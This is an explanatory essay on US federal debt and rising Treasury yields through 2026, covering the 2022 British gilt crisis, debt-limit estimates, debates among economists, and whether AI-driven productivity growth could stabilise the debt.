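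Bassetto and colleagues break down the debt that private investors held in December 2020 by when it was due. About 35 percent was due within a year, 32 percent in one to five years, 14 percent in five to ten years, and 10 percent later than that. The rest had payments linked to inflation or to short-term rates. The table shows what would happen if the rate on new borrowing jumped from 1.6 to 4.5 percent and stayed there. For simplicity, it keeps total debt constant and leaves the linked bonds at the old rate.

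| Time since the jump | Share refinanced | Average interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1.6% |
| 1 year | 35% | 2.6% |
| 5 years | 67% | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 81% | 3.9% |

The actual average interest rate on federal debt rose from about 1.6 percent in 2021 to about 3.3 percent in 2024. Net interest rose from $352 billion to about $880 billion over the same period and kept rising into 2026.

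As short-term rates rose, the Federal Reserve almost immediately had to pay more interest on the bank reserves it had created to buy bonds. By the autumn of 2022 it was paying out more than it earned, and it stopped sending profits to the Treasury.

The lag between a rise in yields and a rise in the average rate on the debt makes a sudden debt spiral less likely, because Congress has years to respond before most of the debt carries the new rate. But interest costs can keep rising long after yields have stopped rising.

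### Britain in September 2022

On September 23, 2022, Britain's new government under Liz Truss announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year, without saying how it would pay for them and without the usual independent forecast. It had already promised expensive energy subsidies, and inflation was about 10 percent. Over three trading days, the yield on 30-year British government bonds (gilts) rose from about 3.8 to 5 percent. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar.

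Pension funds made the fall in bond prices much worse. When long-term yields fall, a fund needs more money today to cover the pensions it must pay decades from now. To protect themselves against this, many funds had borrowed money to buy more gilts.

A fund could put up £25 and borrow £75 to own £100 of long-term gilts. If yields rose as they did that week, the gilts would be worth only about £80, and the fund's stake would shrink from £25 to £5. If its lenders insisted that the stake stay at a quarter of the total, the fund would have to find £15 in cash at once or sell £60 of gilts. The higher yields had improved most funds' long-term finances, since their pension promises now cost less to cover, but that did not give them cash. The funds sold gilts, which lowered prices and led lenders to demand more cash.

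On September 28 the Bank of England said it would buy long-term gilts for 13 working days. The 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day, before the government had withdrawn any of its tax cuts, which suggests that forced selling had caused much of the rise. The Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts but bought only about £19 billion, and it had sold them all by January. In October a new finance minister canceled most of the tax cuts, and Truss resigned.

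The episode shows that a rich country that borrows in its own currency can lose investors' confidence within days. Dynan and Elmendorf's account of a crisis includes the same kind of forced selling. It could happen in the United States, where hedge funds have bought many Treasury securities with borrowed money. These funds sold heavily in the market turmoil of March 2020.

But Britain's central bank ended the panic quickly, as critics of the Greek comparison would have expected. No particular level of debt or yields had set it off. Britain's 30-year yield passed 5 percent again in the autumn of 2023, this time gradually, and there was no panic. The dollar's role also gives the United States some protection that Britain lacks, since investors usually bought dollars in earlier scares.

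### The Fitch downgrade

Fitch, one of the three large rating agencies, lowered the US rating from AAA to AA+ on August 1, 2023. It expected the government's finances to worsen over the next three years, and it criticized the repeated confrontations over the debt ceiling. Congress had settled the latest one two months earlier.

Yields had fallen after the 2011 downgrade, but they rose after this one. The 10-year yield climbed from about 4 percent to a brief peak of 5 percent in October. This response was more worrying and closer to Minarik's tipping point. However, the economy was growing faster than expected, the Federal Reserve was signaling that it would keep rates high, and the Treasury had announced larger bond auctions in the same week as the downgrade. By the end of December the yield was back below 4 percent, although the budget had not improved.

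### The Penn Wharton limit

In an October 2023 analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Jagadeesh Gokhale and Kent Smetters, who had estimated the government's fiscal gap two decades earlier, put the limit on US debt at about 200 percent of GDP. They estimated that Congress had about 20 years to act. After that, they argued, no tax increase or spending cut could prevent the government from defaulting, either openly or through inflation.

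In their model, crowding out shrinks the economy and the tax base. Stabilizing the debt then requires higher taxes, which shrink the economy further, until no tax rate raises enough revenue to cover the interest.

Gokhale and Smetters chose assumptions that make the limit as high as possible. They assumed that investors keep believing until the last moment that Congress will stabilize the debt, and that Congress eventually does so with a broad tax that does relatively little economic damage. Without some correction of this kind, the model has no solution, because investors who expect a default in a given year would refuse to lend the year before, investors who might have lent earlier would anticipate this and also refuse, and so on back to the present. They thought 175 percent was a more plausible limit than 200. They dismissed Japan's higher debt as a guide because Japanese households save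 much more.

The 20-year figure also depends on interest rates. The table shows projected debt ratios, starting from the rates used by the Social Security Administration.

| Interest rates | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 144% | 163% | 188% |
| 0.5 points higher | 154% | 177% | 207% |
| 1 point higher | 165% | 192% | 229% |
| 1.5 points higher | 177% | 210% | 253% |

At baseline interest rates, debt does not reach even 175 percent of GDP until after 2045. The forecast of 2040 to 2045 depends on the further, reasonable assumption that investors will demand higher rates as the debt grows.

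In June 2026 the Penn Wharton Budget Model raised the limit to about 210 percent and moved the date to between 2045 and 2051, depending on how fast health costs grow. The new date was about five years later than the one it had given less than three years before. Smetters (2023) had told Congress that debt would reach unsustainable levels within two decades, and he still put the limit about 20 years away in *The national debt's 20-year deadline and baby boomers' spending problem* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

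The estimates are not fully comparable, because the newer model calculates how debt raises interest rates and shrinks the economy. With health costs growing at their historical pace, these effects bring debt to 210 percent of GDP by 2045, compared with 169 percent if CBO's interest rates are taken as given. With the same growth in health costs, there is a 25 percent chance of reaching the limit within 14 years. Holding the debt at the limit would take an extra tax of about 15 percent on all wages, roughly three times the result of a simple calculation.

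The 210 percent limit is approximate. Smetters and his coauthor Hangjun He chose it because many of their simulated economies became unstable above it, but they say that larger debts can sometimes last. If foreigners bought 20 percent of new debt instead of the assumed 40 percent or so, the date would come two to four years sooner.

They also say that they are not forecasting when a crisis will happen, and the model does not estimate the probability that investors will lose faith in Congress before the debt reaches the limit. Even the later date depends partly on asset prices. Growth in household wealth helped raise the limit after 2023, so a sharp fall in share prices could lower it and bring the date closer.

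## Yields above 5 percent and the renewed dispute: 2025 and 2026

While the Penn Wharton Budget Model was moving its limit further away, investors began to demand higher interest rates. In October 2026 the 10-year Treasury yield reached 5.35 percent, its highest since 2002. Several economists who had argued for years against debt warnings began to issue their own.

### Tariffs, a downgrade and a tax law

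On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all imports. Investors first sold stocks and bought Treasury securities, as they had in 2008 and 2011, and the 10-year yield fell to about 4.0 percent. Within a week the yield was back up to about 4.5 percent, even though stocks had lost more than a tenth of their value, and the dollar had fallen about 3 percent against other major currencies. Rubin and his coauthors had described this combination of rising yields, falling stocks and a falling dollar in 2004, and it suggested that investors saw the United States itself as the risk.

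The scare was short. On April 9 Trump suspended most of the new tariffs, saying he had been watching the bond market. The Treasury sold 10-year notes without trouble the same day. As in March 2020, some of the selling came from hedge funds that had bought Treasury securities with borrowed money, and it had little to do with the budget. But the dollar ended the year about 9 percent lower.

On May 16, 2025, Moody's lowered the US rating from Aaa to Aa1, its equivalent of AA+. It was the last of the three large agencies to remove the top rating, and it expected the deficit to grow from 6.4 percent of GDP in 2024 to nearly 9 percent in 2035. Ray Dalio, the hedge-fund founder, was already forecasting a debt crisis in about three years. The 30-year yield passed 5 percent on the first trading day after the downgrade, and a poorly received auction of 20-year bonds pushed yields up again on May 21.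 Dynan and Elmendorf write that such an auction could start a crisis. No crisis followed, and by the end of June the 10-year yield was down to about 4.2 percent.

The tax law Trump signed on July 4 extended most of the 2017 tax cuts, added new ones and cut Medicaid. CBO estimated that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, before interest. The Center for American Progress put the tax cuts alone at $5.8 trillion after adjusting for the size of the economy, nearly three times all the tax increases that House Democrats had proposed in their main spending bill under President Biden. Yields barely reacted, and the 10-year yield ended 2025 at about 4.2 percent. Investors had expected the law for months, the Federal Reserve was cutting its short-term rate, and the new tariffs were bringing in revenue.

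In February 2026 CBO projected that debt would grow from 101 percent of GDP that year to 120 percent in 2036 and 175 percent in 2056. Its projection for 2055 was more than 15 percentage points higher than the one it made a year earlier. In *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget attributes the increase mainly to the tax law and higher interest rates. Interest accounts for all of the projected growth in the deficit, rising from 3.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 6.9 percent in 2056, while primary deficits stay at around 2 percent over the long run. CBO finished its figures before the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs, so the outlook was already a little worse than CBO projected.

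### The 10-year yield passes 5 percent

War with Iran began in late February 2026, when the 10-year yield was about 4 percent. Oil prices and inflation rose, and investors stopped expecting the Federal Reserve to cut rates.

| Date | 10-year yield |
| --- | --- |
| Late February 2026 | about 4.0% |
| September 15 | 5.03% |
| October 7 | 5.35% |
| Early November | 4.84% |
| December 3 | 5.07% |

The 10-year Treasury yield rose more in the July to September quarter than in any other quarter this century, according to Reuters' *10 year US Treasury yield hits highest since 2002* (2026). In September the Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate for the first time since 2023. The yield then fell by half a percentage point in a month as shares in AI companies dropped, but it was back above 5 percent at the start of December, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting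 Borrowing Costs* (2026) reported.

A 5 percent yield has no special economic meaning. Paul Donovan of the bank UBS told clients that it hardly differs from 4.9 percent except politically (Pringle, *As 10-year Treasury yield hits 5%*, 2026). The inflation-adjusted yield is more informative. Inflation-protected 10-year bonds yielded 2.93 percent on December 3, according to Yicai's Chinese market report *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026); the 2007 average was about 2.3 percent. Earlier in the year, Dynan and Elmendorf had offered the reassurance that real yields were no higher than in 2007. That is no longer true, though real yields are still below the 4.3 percent of January 2000.

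The deficit for the budget year that ended on September 30 was $1.99 trillion, which is large for a year without a recession. It rose 12 percent because spending grew by 6 percent and revenue by only 3 percent. Net interest cost $1.05 trillion, according to the Treasury's final figures (Ma 2026, *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*). The Peter G. Peterson Foundation puts that at 3.2 percent of GDP (CRFB estimates 3.4 percent), above the previous record from 1991. Interest took about 19 percent of revenue, close to the one-fifth that Ferguson had warned of in 2010.

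The previous record for interest costs was set in 1991, the year before Figgie predicted national bankruptcy, and costs fell for most of the following three decades. That precedent offers limited reassurance, because costs were high in 1991 as a result of high interest rates, which had plenty of room to fall. In 2026 the average rate on the debt was only 3.5 percent, but the debt was more than twice as large relative to the economy. Most new borrowing also carried a higher rate than the debt it replaced.

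*U.S. debt is increasingly at the mercy of the market* (Ma, 2026) cites a CRFB estimate that if yields stayed about 1 percentage point above CBO's projections, the government would owe another $3.5 trillion after ten years. Higher yields also raise interest costs faster than they used to, because the Treasury has been selling more short-term securities and using some of the money to buy back long-term bonds. This saves interest as long as short-term rates are lower, but the government has to refinance more of its debt each year at prevailing rates.

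### Expected interest rates or a premium for risk

Nouriel Roubini, who had forecast a hard landing for the dollar in 2005, now lists several possible causes of the rise in yields. In *Where Will the Global Bond Rout Hit Growth and Equities*, he describes two ways deficits could raise them. If investors expect the central bank to create money to cover the deficits, they will want compensation for inflation. If they expect it to refuse, they will want compensation for the risk of default.

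The bond market gives little support to the first. On December 3 ordinary 10-year bonds yielded 2.1 percentage points more than inflation-protected ones, so investors expected inflation of roughly 2 percent a year, close to the Federal Reserve's target. That difference had hardly changed since the end of 2025, so almost all of the increase in yields was in real yields.

Economists divide the ten-year yield into the average short-term rate investors expect over the ten years and the term premium, the extra yield for holding a long bond. Nobody can observe either part, so economists estimate them with models. The table uses one such model, from the San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* (2026).

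| | November 20, 2025 | November 19, 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-year yield | 3.54% | 4.72% | +1.18 |
| 10-year yield | 4.17% | 5.04% | +0.87 |
| Expected short-term rates over 10 years | 3.06% | 3.72% | +0.66 |
| 10-year term premium | 1.11% | 1.31% | +0.20 |

By this estimate, about three-quarters of the rise came from expected short-term rates. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models over a slightly different period, from the end of 2025 to October 16, 2026. In two of them, including the San Francisco Fed's, expected rates account for nearly all the increase. In the third, the term premium accounts for slightly less than half, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026).

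The first two rows of the table do not depend on a model, and they support the same conclusion. Two-year yields rose more than 10-year yields, and the 30-year yield rose least, from about 4.8 percent at the end of 2025 to 5.4 percent in early December. An investor who fears that the government will be in trouble in 15 years has no reason to sell 2-year notes first. The same pattern counted against Krugman's forecast in the years after 2003.

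### Brooks's test

Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thinks the main cause is a growing premium for fiscal risk. Yields normally fall when economic news is weak. In August 2026 they kept rising despite a run of disappointing data, which Brooks took as a sign that demand for Treasury securities was weaker than it looked (Ma 2026, *U.S. debt is even worse than it seems*). But fighting with Iran intensified in the same weeks and oil prices rose, giving investors another reason to expect higher rates.

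His second argument is more precise. In early November the midterm elections and a steep fall in AI shares came within days of each other, and Brooks used the turmoil as a natural experiment. He looked at the forward yield, which is the yield that current bond prices imply for a period in the future. For a 10-year loan starting ten years from now, it is roughly:

**forward yield = 2 × 20-year yield − 10-year yield**

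If 10-year bonds yield 5.0 percent and 20-year bonds 5.4 percent, the forward yield for the second ten years is 5.8 percent. It excludes the next ten years of Federal Reserve policy, so it should mostly reflect lasting worries. Brooks reasoned that if borrowing by AI companies had pushed up long-term yields, the forward yield should have dropped along with AI shares. The 2-year and 10-year yields dropped, but the forward yield did not. He concluded that yields were up "because of mounting fiscal stress, not because of AI."

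The test is clever, but it is good evidence only that AI borrowing does not explain yields for the late 2030s and 2040s. Few people thought it did, since the companies are borrowing for data centers they are building now. The 10-year yield, the one that had risen above 5 percent, did fall with AI shares, as the rival theory predicts. The test also covers a single week, in which an election may have changed what investors expected Congress to do about taxes and spending.

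The same kind of arithmetic, applied to the 10-year and 30-year yields, gives an implied yield for years 11 to 30. That yield rose from about 5.2 percent at the end of 2025 to 5.6 percent in early December 2026. The increase of 0.4 percentage points was less than half the rise in the 10-year yield. A lasting premium for fiscal risk should raise these distant yields too, so any such premium grew by at most roughly 0.4 points in 2026, unless something else was pulling distant yields down.

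Investors may also have added some of the premium earlier. Hanno Lustig was one of the economists who had found Treasury securities overpriced. In *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026), he argues that investors now pay much less for the safety of these securities, while the Federal Reserve and financial regulators still treat them as safe. He wants the Federal Reserve to commit to staying out of the bond market except in narrowly defined circumstances, so that Congress can see from yields how much more it can borrow. The IMF likewise wrote in April 2026 that the growing supply of Treasury securities was reducing their safety premium.

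### Oil, war and data centers

The strongest evidence that the war raised yields is that they rose in many countries at once, which a problem specific to the US budget would not obviously explain. By April the British government's 10-year yield had risen by as much as 0.6 percentage points since the war began, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026). On October 7 the British yield was 5.45 percent, slightly above the American yield, and the French yield was 4.88 percent.

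It might do so indirectly, however. The IMF estimates that when a larger supply of US debt raises American yields, foreign yields rise by almost as much. Britain, France and Japan also have large deficits. So although the war would make yields rise simultaneously across countries, American deficits could do so too.

Higher oil prices do not easily explain how long investors expect high rates to last. A war that raises fuel prices for a year or two gives the Federal Reserve a reason to keep rates high for about that long. It does not explain why investors expect short-term rates to average 0.7 percentage points higher over a decade, or why real yields rose so much. Some lasting change in saving or investment seems necessary to explain both.

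Investment in AI is one possible cause of the rise in real rates. Technology companies have been selling large amounts of bonds to pay for data centers, and those bonds compete with the Treasury's. Lawler noticed that expected real rates started to climb at about the time the companies' borrowing needs began to surge, though he did not claim that one caused the other. Brooks objects that corporate borrowing is far below its level during the internet boom around 2000. But real yields are also well below their level then, so the objection does little to rule out AI investment as a cause.

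Deficits are another possible explanation. They can raise real interest rates even when investors are not worried about the debt, because the government competes with companies building data centers for the same savings. But the debt ratio rose by only about one percentage point in 2026, which by CBO's rule of thumb adds 0.02 points to long-term rates. That cannot explain a sudden increase of a full percentage point, though the rule does imply that years of rising debt have made higher rates more likely.

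The war and strong investment probably account for most of the increase in yields since February, and fear about the budget for some of it, perhaps a few tenths of a point. The Treasury pays 5 percent whatever the cause, but the cause affects what happens next. Peace would lower oil prices within months, and an investment boom should eventually bring faster growth. A premium for fiscal risk would probably last until Congress acted.

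### Economists who changed their minds

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, had spent years criticizing calls for austerity. In 2026 he and Bobby Kogan wrote a Center for American Progress report on why debt matters more than it used to. They say people like them used to be reassured because primary deficits were small enough to close without much pain and interest rates were far below the growth rate. In 2016, when debt was 76 percent of GDP, interest minus the Federal Reserve's payments to the Treasury was the smallest share of GDP since 1918.

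Neither fact still holds. They calculate that stopping the rise in the debt ratio would take tax increases or spending cuts of 2.6 percent of GDP, or about $840 billion a year, assuming Congress makes the temporary parts of the 2025 law permanent and most of the tariffs expire with Trump's term. They also cite Auerbach and Yagan's evidence that Congress no longer responds to a worse outlook.

They attributed their change of mind to changes in specific figures. They did not accept all of the older warnings, and they still expect the government to be able to pay its lenders unless Congress refuses to raise the debt ceiling. They worry that a market scare would push Congress into cutting programs for the poor. In his newsletter, econjared, Bernstein has called the fiscal risk more of a "slow burn than a sudden shock". In September, with the 10-year yield near 5 percent, he sounded more alarmed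 in the New York Times, writing that he could not name the day "when the fire will ignite", but that it was getting closer.

CRFB's *Even Fiscal Doves Now Worry About the Debt* lists seven people who have changed their minds in this way. Noah Smith's newsletter had called Summers's anxiety about the 2021 stimulus misplaced. In 2022 Smith expected interest rates to come down, but he began to worry in 2023 and by 2025 described his mood as panic. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab cites estimates that a decade of legislation has raised interest rates by one percentage point, which costs someone buying a typical house about $2,500 a year. That rise in rates is about twice what CBO's rule gives for the whole increase in the debt ratio since 2016, although investors may also be reacting to debt they expect in the future.

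The seven are not fully independent. They read the same yields and CRFB charts, and some of them were persuading one another. After a podcast on the subject, the economist Justin Wolfers joked that he and his host, Derek Thompson, had each tried to cite the other as the surprising convert. Bowles, Simpson and Sessions had relied on each other in a similar way in 2011, but yields were falling then.

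Ed Yardeni, a market analyst, has a simpler rule, which is to worry about a debt crisis when bond investors do. In the 1980s he coined the term "bond vigilantes" for investors who punish large deficits by selling bonds. He considers yields of 4 to 5 percent normal for a healthy economy and was unworried for most of the summer, but in mid-September he wrote that he was "starting to worry now" (Ma, 2026, *Treasury yields are already blowing up the CBO's long-term forecasts*). His rule has kept him from many false alarms, but it can't give early warning, because it relies on the market reaction that a forecast is supposed to anticipate.

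### Galbraith's arithmetic

James Galbraith still holds the view he argued in a 2011 policy note for the Levy Economics Institute, that CBO's projections looked unsustainable only because CBO assumed the real interest rate on the debt would exceed the real growth rate. He therefore advised keeping interest rates down, leaving Social Security and Medicare alone, and not worrying if the debt ratio rose for a while. Interest rates did stay low, and the ratio rose only slowly between 2012 and 2019, so the note has proved much more accurate than most forecasts of that year.

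He repeats the argument in *Congress is Rightly Tired of Budget Boys Crying “Wolf!”*, his reply to Kogan and Bernstein, published by the Levy Economics Institute. The government pays an average of 3.447 percent on its debt and inflation is about 3.4 percent, so the real interest rate is roughly zero, while real growth is 1.5 to 2 percent. Since growth is well above the interest rate, he writes, the debt ratio should eventually stabilize.

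The debt equation confirms this, but it also shows where the ratio would stabilize. The table starts from debt of 100 percent of GDP and keeps the primary deficit at its fiscal 2026 level of 2.9 percent of GDP. For Galbraith's figures, it uses the upper end of his growth range.

| | r | g | Rise in the first year | Ratio after 30 years | Where the ratio settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
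| Fiscal 2026 rates | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5 points | 112% | 123% |
| Galbraith's figures | 3.45% | 5.4% | 1.0 points | 124% | 157% |
| Interest at 5% on all debt | 5.0% | 5.4% | 2.5 points | 172% | 764% |
| The same with 2.1% inflation | 5.0% | 4.1% | 3.8 points | 228% | never |

On his own numbers, the ratio reaches 124 percent after 30 years. That is much lower than CBO's 175 percent, so he is right that the official projection depends on interest rates rising relative to growth. But 124 percent is still well above today's level, and the ratio would still be climbing.

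The weak point is the 3.447 percent, an average that still includes many bonds sold when rates were very low. New 10-year bonds pay about 5 percent. The third row shows what happens if the whole debt eventually carries that rate, and the fourth adds the inflation rate that bond investors expect. These rows overstate the near-term effect, because the average would take years to reach 5 percent and short-term securities carry somewhat lower rates. But the real yield on new 10-year bonds, 2.9 percent, is already above Galbraith's figure for real growth, so r exceeds g for new long-term borrowing.

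Galbraith answers that the government owes so much that higher interest rates give bondholders a lot of extra income, some of which they spend. That raises output and prices, so g goes up along with r. If he is right, the debt ratio is safe because inflation reduces the value of the debt, but people who bought 10-year bonds in 2026 expecting 2 percent inflation will lose money, much as bondholders did from 2021 to 2023.

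He also says that the debt ratio has stabilized since the pandemic and that the primary deficit is not unusually high for the years since 2008. The ratio has been close to 100 percent since 2020, but unexpected inflation accounts for much of that stability. The primary deficit averaged about 2 percent of GDP from 2014 to 2019, when unemployment was mostly higher than in 2026. His claim that cuts to the primary deficit regularly cause recessions fits some episodes but not others. Congress tightened the budget in the 1990s and from 2011 to 2013, and the economy kept growing for years afterward.

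### The IMF's warning and the Treasury's reply

On October 14, a week after the peak in yields, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said at the fund's annual meetings in Bangkok that growth would help the United States reduce its debt but "cannot deliver fast enough the necessary adjustments". She counted the United States and European countries among the "worst offenders" (Lawder and Shalal, *IMF calls for US to cut deficits amid bond woes*, 2026). Rodrigo Valdes, who runs the IMF's fiscal department, said the jump in yields had led the fund to make its message more urgent (International Business Times, *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back*, 2026).

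In February, IMF staff had called for fiscal changes equal to 4 percent of GDP, or about $1.3 trillion a year (EconoTimes, *IMF Staff Urges U.S. Fiscal Changes Equal to 4% of GDP*, 2026). That is one and a half times Kogan and Bernstein's figure, mainly because the IMF wants the debt ratio to fall, while they calculated only what would stop it from rising.

David Zervos, an adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, answered that people should remember "how messy their forecasts have been", citing the IMF's optimistic outlooks before the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the global crisis of 2008. In both cases the IMF failed to foresee a crisis, which is little reason to dismiss its warnings of one. He could have made a better case by citing the many debt warnings that were not followed by a crisis.

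Georgieva's claim was also more a claim about arithmetic than a forecast, and CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, had said much the same days earlier. Bessent thinks steady growth of 3 percent, helped by AI, would be enough. Swagel thinks it would take 5 to 6 percent, according to *With U.S. debt above $40 trillion, the IMF chief warns* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Bessent has also said he is working on a plan to reduce the deficit, but he has not published it.

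### Whether this is a fiscal crisis

A loss of confidence has to be abrupt to count as a fiscal crisis, and the rise in yields in 2026 was large but gradual. The 10-year Treasury yield took more than seven months to climb by 1.35 percentage points. In September 2022 Britain's 30-year yield rose by almost as much in three trading days. In April 2026 the IMF judged that no recent market scare in the United States, Japan or Europe had matched the British one. American yields then rose a lot, but over months, and in October Britain was still paying slightly more to borrow than the United States.

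Auctions are the most direct test of whether the government can borrow. Dealers trade the new securities before each auction, which establishes a market yield to compare with the result. If the Treasury has to pay a higher yield than that, traders say the auction "tailed", meaning that demand was weaker than expected. A series of auctions tailed in the weeks before October 6. On that day, the Treasury sold $58 billion of 3-year notes at slightly less than the market yield (Conlon and Bhaimiya, 2026, *10-year Treasury note yield hits highest level since 2002*, CNBC).

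The Treasury planned to sell $39 billion of 10-year notes the next day, with yields at their peak. By October 8 the 10-year yield had fallen to 5.22 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026). Such a fall would be unusual after a disastrous auction. Buyers turned up, which matters more than whether the auction was weak. A tail of 0.02 percentage points on $39 billion would add only about $8 million a year in interest.

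How Treasury bonds are traded and who owns them are better reasons for concern. In August the Treasury doubled the size of some of its long-term bond buybacks to make the bonds easier to trade. Yields fell briefly, then continued to rise. Each buyback of the longest bonds is worth about $4 billion in a $32 trillion market, too little to affect yields much. Foreign central banks own a smaller share of the debt than before, and hedge funds own more. Hedge funds respond faster to prices, and those that borrow to buy bonds may have to sell quickly, as British pension funds did.

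Two episodes in late 2026 suggest that the United States had not reached Minarik's tipping point, at which bad economic news raises a government's borrowing costs. When AI shares plunged in early November, investors bought Treasury securities, and yields fell. On December 4 the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Mortgage News Daily's *Huge Miss in Payrolls, But Lower Unemployment* reported that stocks weakened and bonds gained. Investors in trouble still treated government debt as the safe choice. The country came closest to the tipping point during a week in April 2025, when they sold it instead, but that episode began with tariffs rather than the debt.

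By these tests there has been no fiscal crisis. Krugman explained his failed 2003 forecast by saying that markets give some countries a lot of leeway. That explanation still fits, although borrowing now costs the government more than it has for two decades. Events so far look more like the slow loss of income that Edelberg and her coauthors expect. The government spends over $1 trillion a year on interest, and home buyers were paying about 7 percent on their mortgages in September.

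The debt ceiling sets the next deadline. Gross debt was $40.3 trillion in October, and the ceiling is $41.1 trillion. The rating agency Scope expects the government to reach the ceiling early in 2027, after which the Treasury could keep paying its bills for several months by moving money between accounts. Congress has always acted in time before, but it has not recently had to do so with the 10-year yield at 5 percent.

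## Whether growth from AI could stabilise the debt

Faster growth is the most popular solution to the debt problem in 2026, largely because it would not require Congress to raise taxes or cut benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting late in the summer that growth was the only way out of debt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*. Angelo (2026) reported in May, in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, that Elon Musk and other business leaders expect artificial intelligence to supply that growth. An earlier productivity boom helped to eliminate the deficit in the 1990s.

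In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a July 2026 paper, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner assume that AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year for 30 years, on top of the 0.1 point that CBO already expects from AI over the next decade. By 2056, GDP would be about 16 percent larger than otherwise, and debt would be 136 percent of GDP instead of 175 percent. Growth shrinks the existing debt relative to GDP and brings in more tax revenue, but these two effects account for less than half of the projected improvement.

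Of that 39-point improvement, 2 points come from revenue growing faster than GDP, and 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 come from non-interest spending growing more slowly than GDP. Social Security benefits, for example, rise only with prices once a worker has retired, and the baseline ties annual appropriations to inflation for the first ten years. So growth would reduce the debt mostly by shrinking non-interest spending relative to the economy, if Congress allowed that. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it would, because revenue and most spending outside the largest benefit programs have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades.

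### The Yale scenarios

The Budget Lab at Yale estimated the fiscal effects of AI in May 2026. In its middle scenario, output per hour grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade, and displaced workers find other jobs. The deficit in 2035 is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and debt is 100.3 percent of GDP instead of 118 percent, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The Center for American Progress interprets the same study as showing debt stable at about 105 percent of GDP. If productivity grows by 3.2 percent a year, the debt ratio is falling by the end of the period.

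These results seem hard to reconcile with *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?* (Wolfers, 2026). Wolfers calculated in November that the economy would have to grow by roughly 6 percent a year after inflation to stabilise the debt, and said that even 3 percent would not be enough. The debt equation gives about 6 percent if the government pays 5 percent on all its debt, inflation is 2.1 percent and the primary deficit stays at 2.9 percent of GDP. If the average interest rate stays at 3.5 percent, it gives about 4.4 percent.

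The equation assumes that the primary deficit grows as fast as GDP, whereas in Yale's model growth shrinks the deficit. Bessent's target of 3 percent growth is therefore defensible if Congress keeps to the spending path in current law, but much too low if spending rises with the economy.

### What economists and AI experts expected

Yale took its 2.5 percent from a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from leading AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public.

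Respondents made two forecasts of the economy. One reflected what they actually expected, and the other assumed rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth after inflation.

| | Expected, 2025–2029 | Expected, 2045–2049 | Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
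| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Top forecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

(Yale used the survey's figure for output per hour, which is also 2.5 percent. Both figures can be right only if total hours worked barely grow.)

The two groups differ less here than in public debate. A 2025 review by Tom Cunningham, cited by the Center for American Progress, found that most economists expected AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, while people in the industry expected much more. Karger and colleagues found that their respondents disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. This contradicts the usual explanation, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for, that AI researchers expect machines to match human abilities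 generally and most economists do not.

AI systems have improved greatly since the survey closed in February, and many of the economists would probably now raise the 14 percent chance they gave to rapid progress. But on the survey's medians, even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the long-run growth forecast by only one percentage point. Better models do little to remove the obstacles the economists expected. They thought that businesses would take years to reorganize around AI, as they had with electricity, and that shortages of power and chips would slow them further.

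Published estimates differ far more than the survey medians. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (December 2025) uses a similar method and estimates a gain of 20 percent over a decade, or about 1.8 points a year. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do (19.9 percent) by the projected gain on each task (175 percent) and by labor's share of costs (57 percent). The paper extrapolates the gain per task from how much newer models helped professionals in experiments, and it assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy never changes.

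### Productivity in 2026

The government first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported on November 5. The government raised the estimate to 4.9 percent on December 8, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

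Productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter, so growth over a full year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the increase since the third quarter of 2025, before the revision. The revised figure implies an increase of about 2.4 percent, if the bureau left earlier quarters unchanged. That is close to Yale's middle scenario and well below 3.2 percent.

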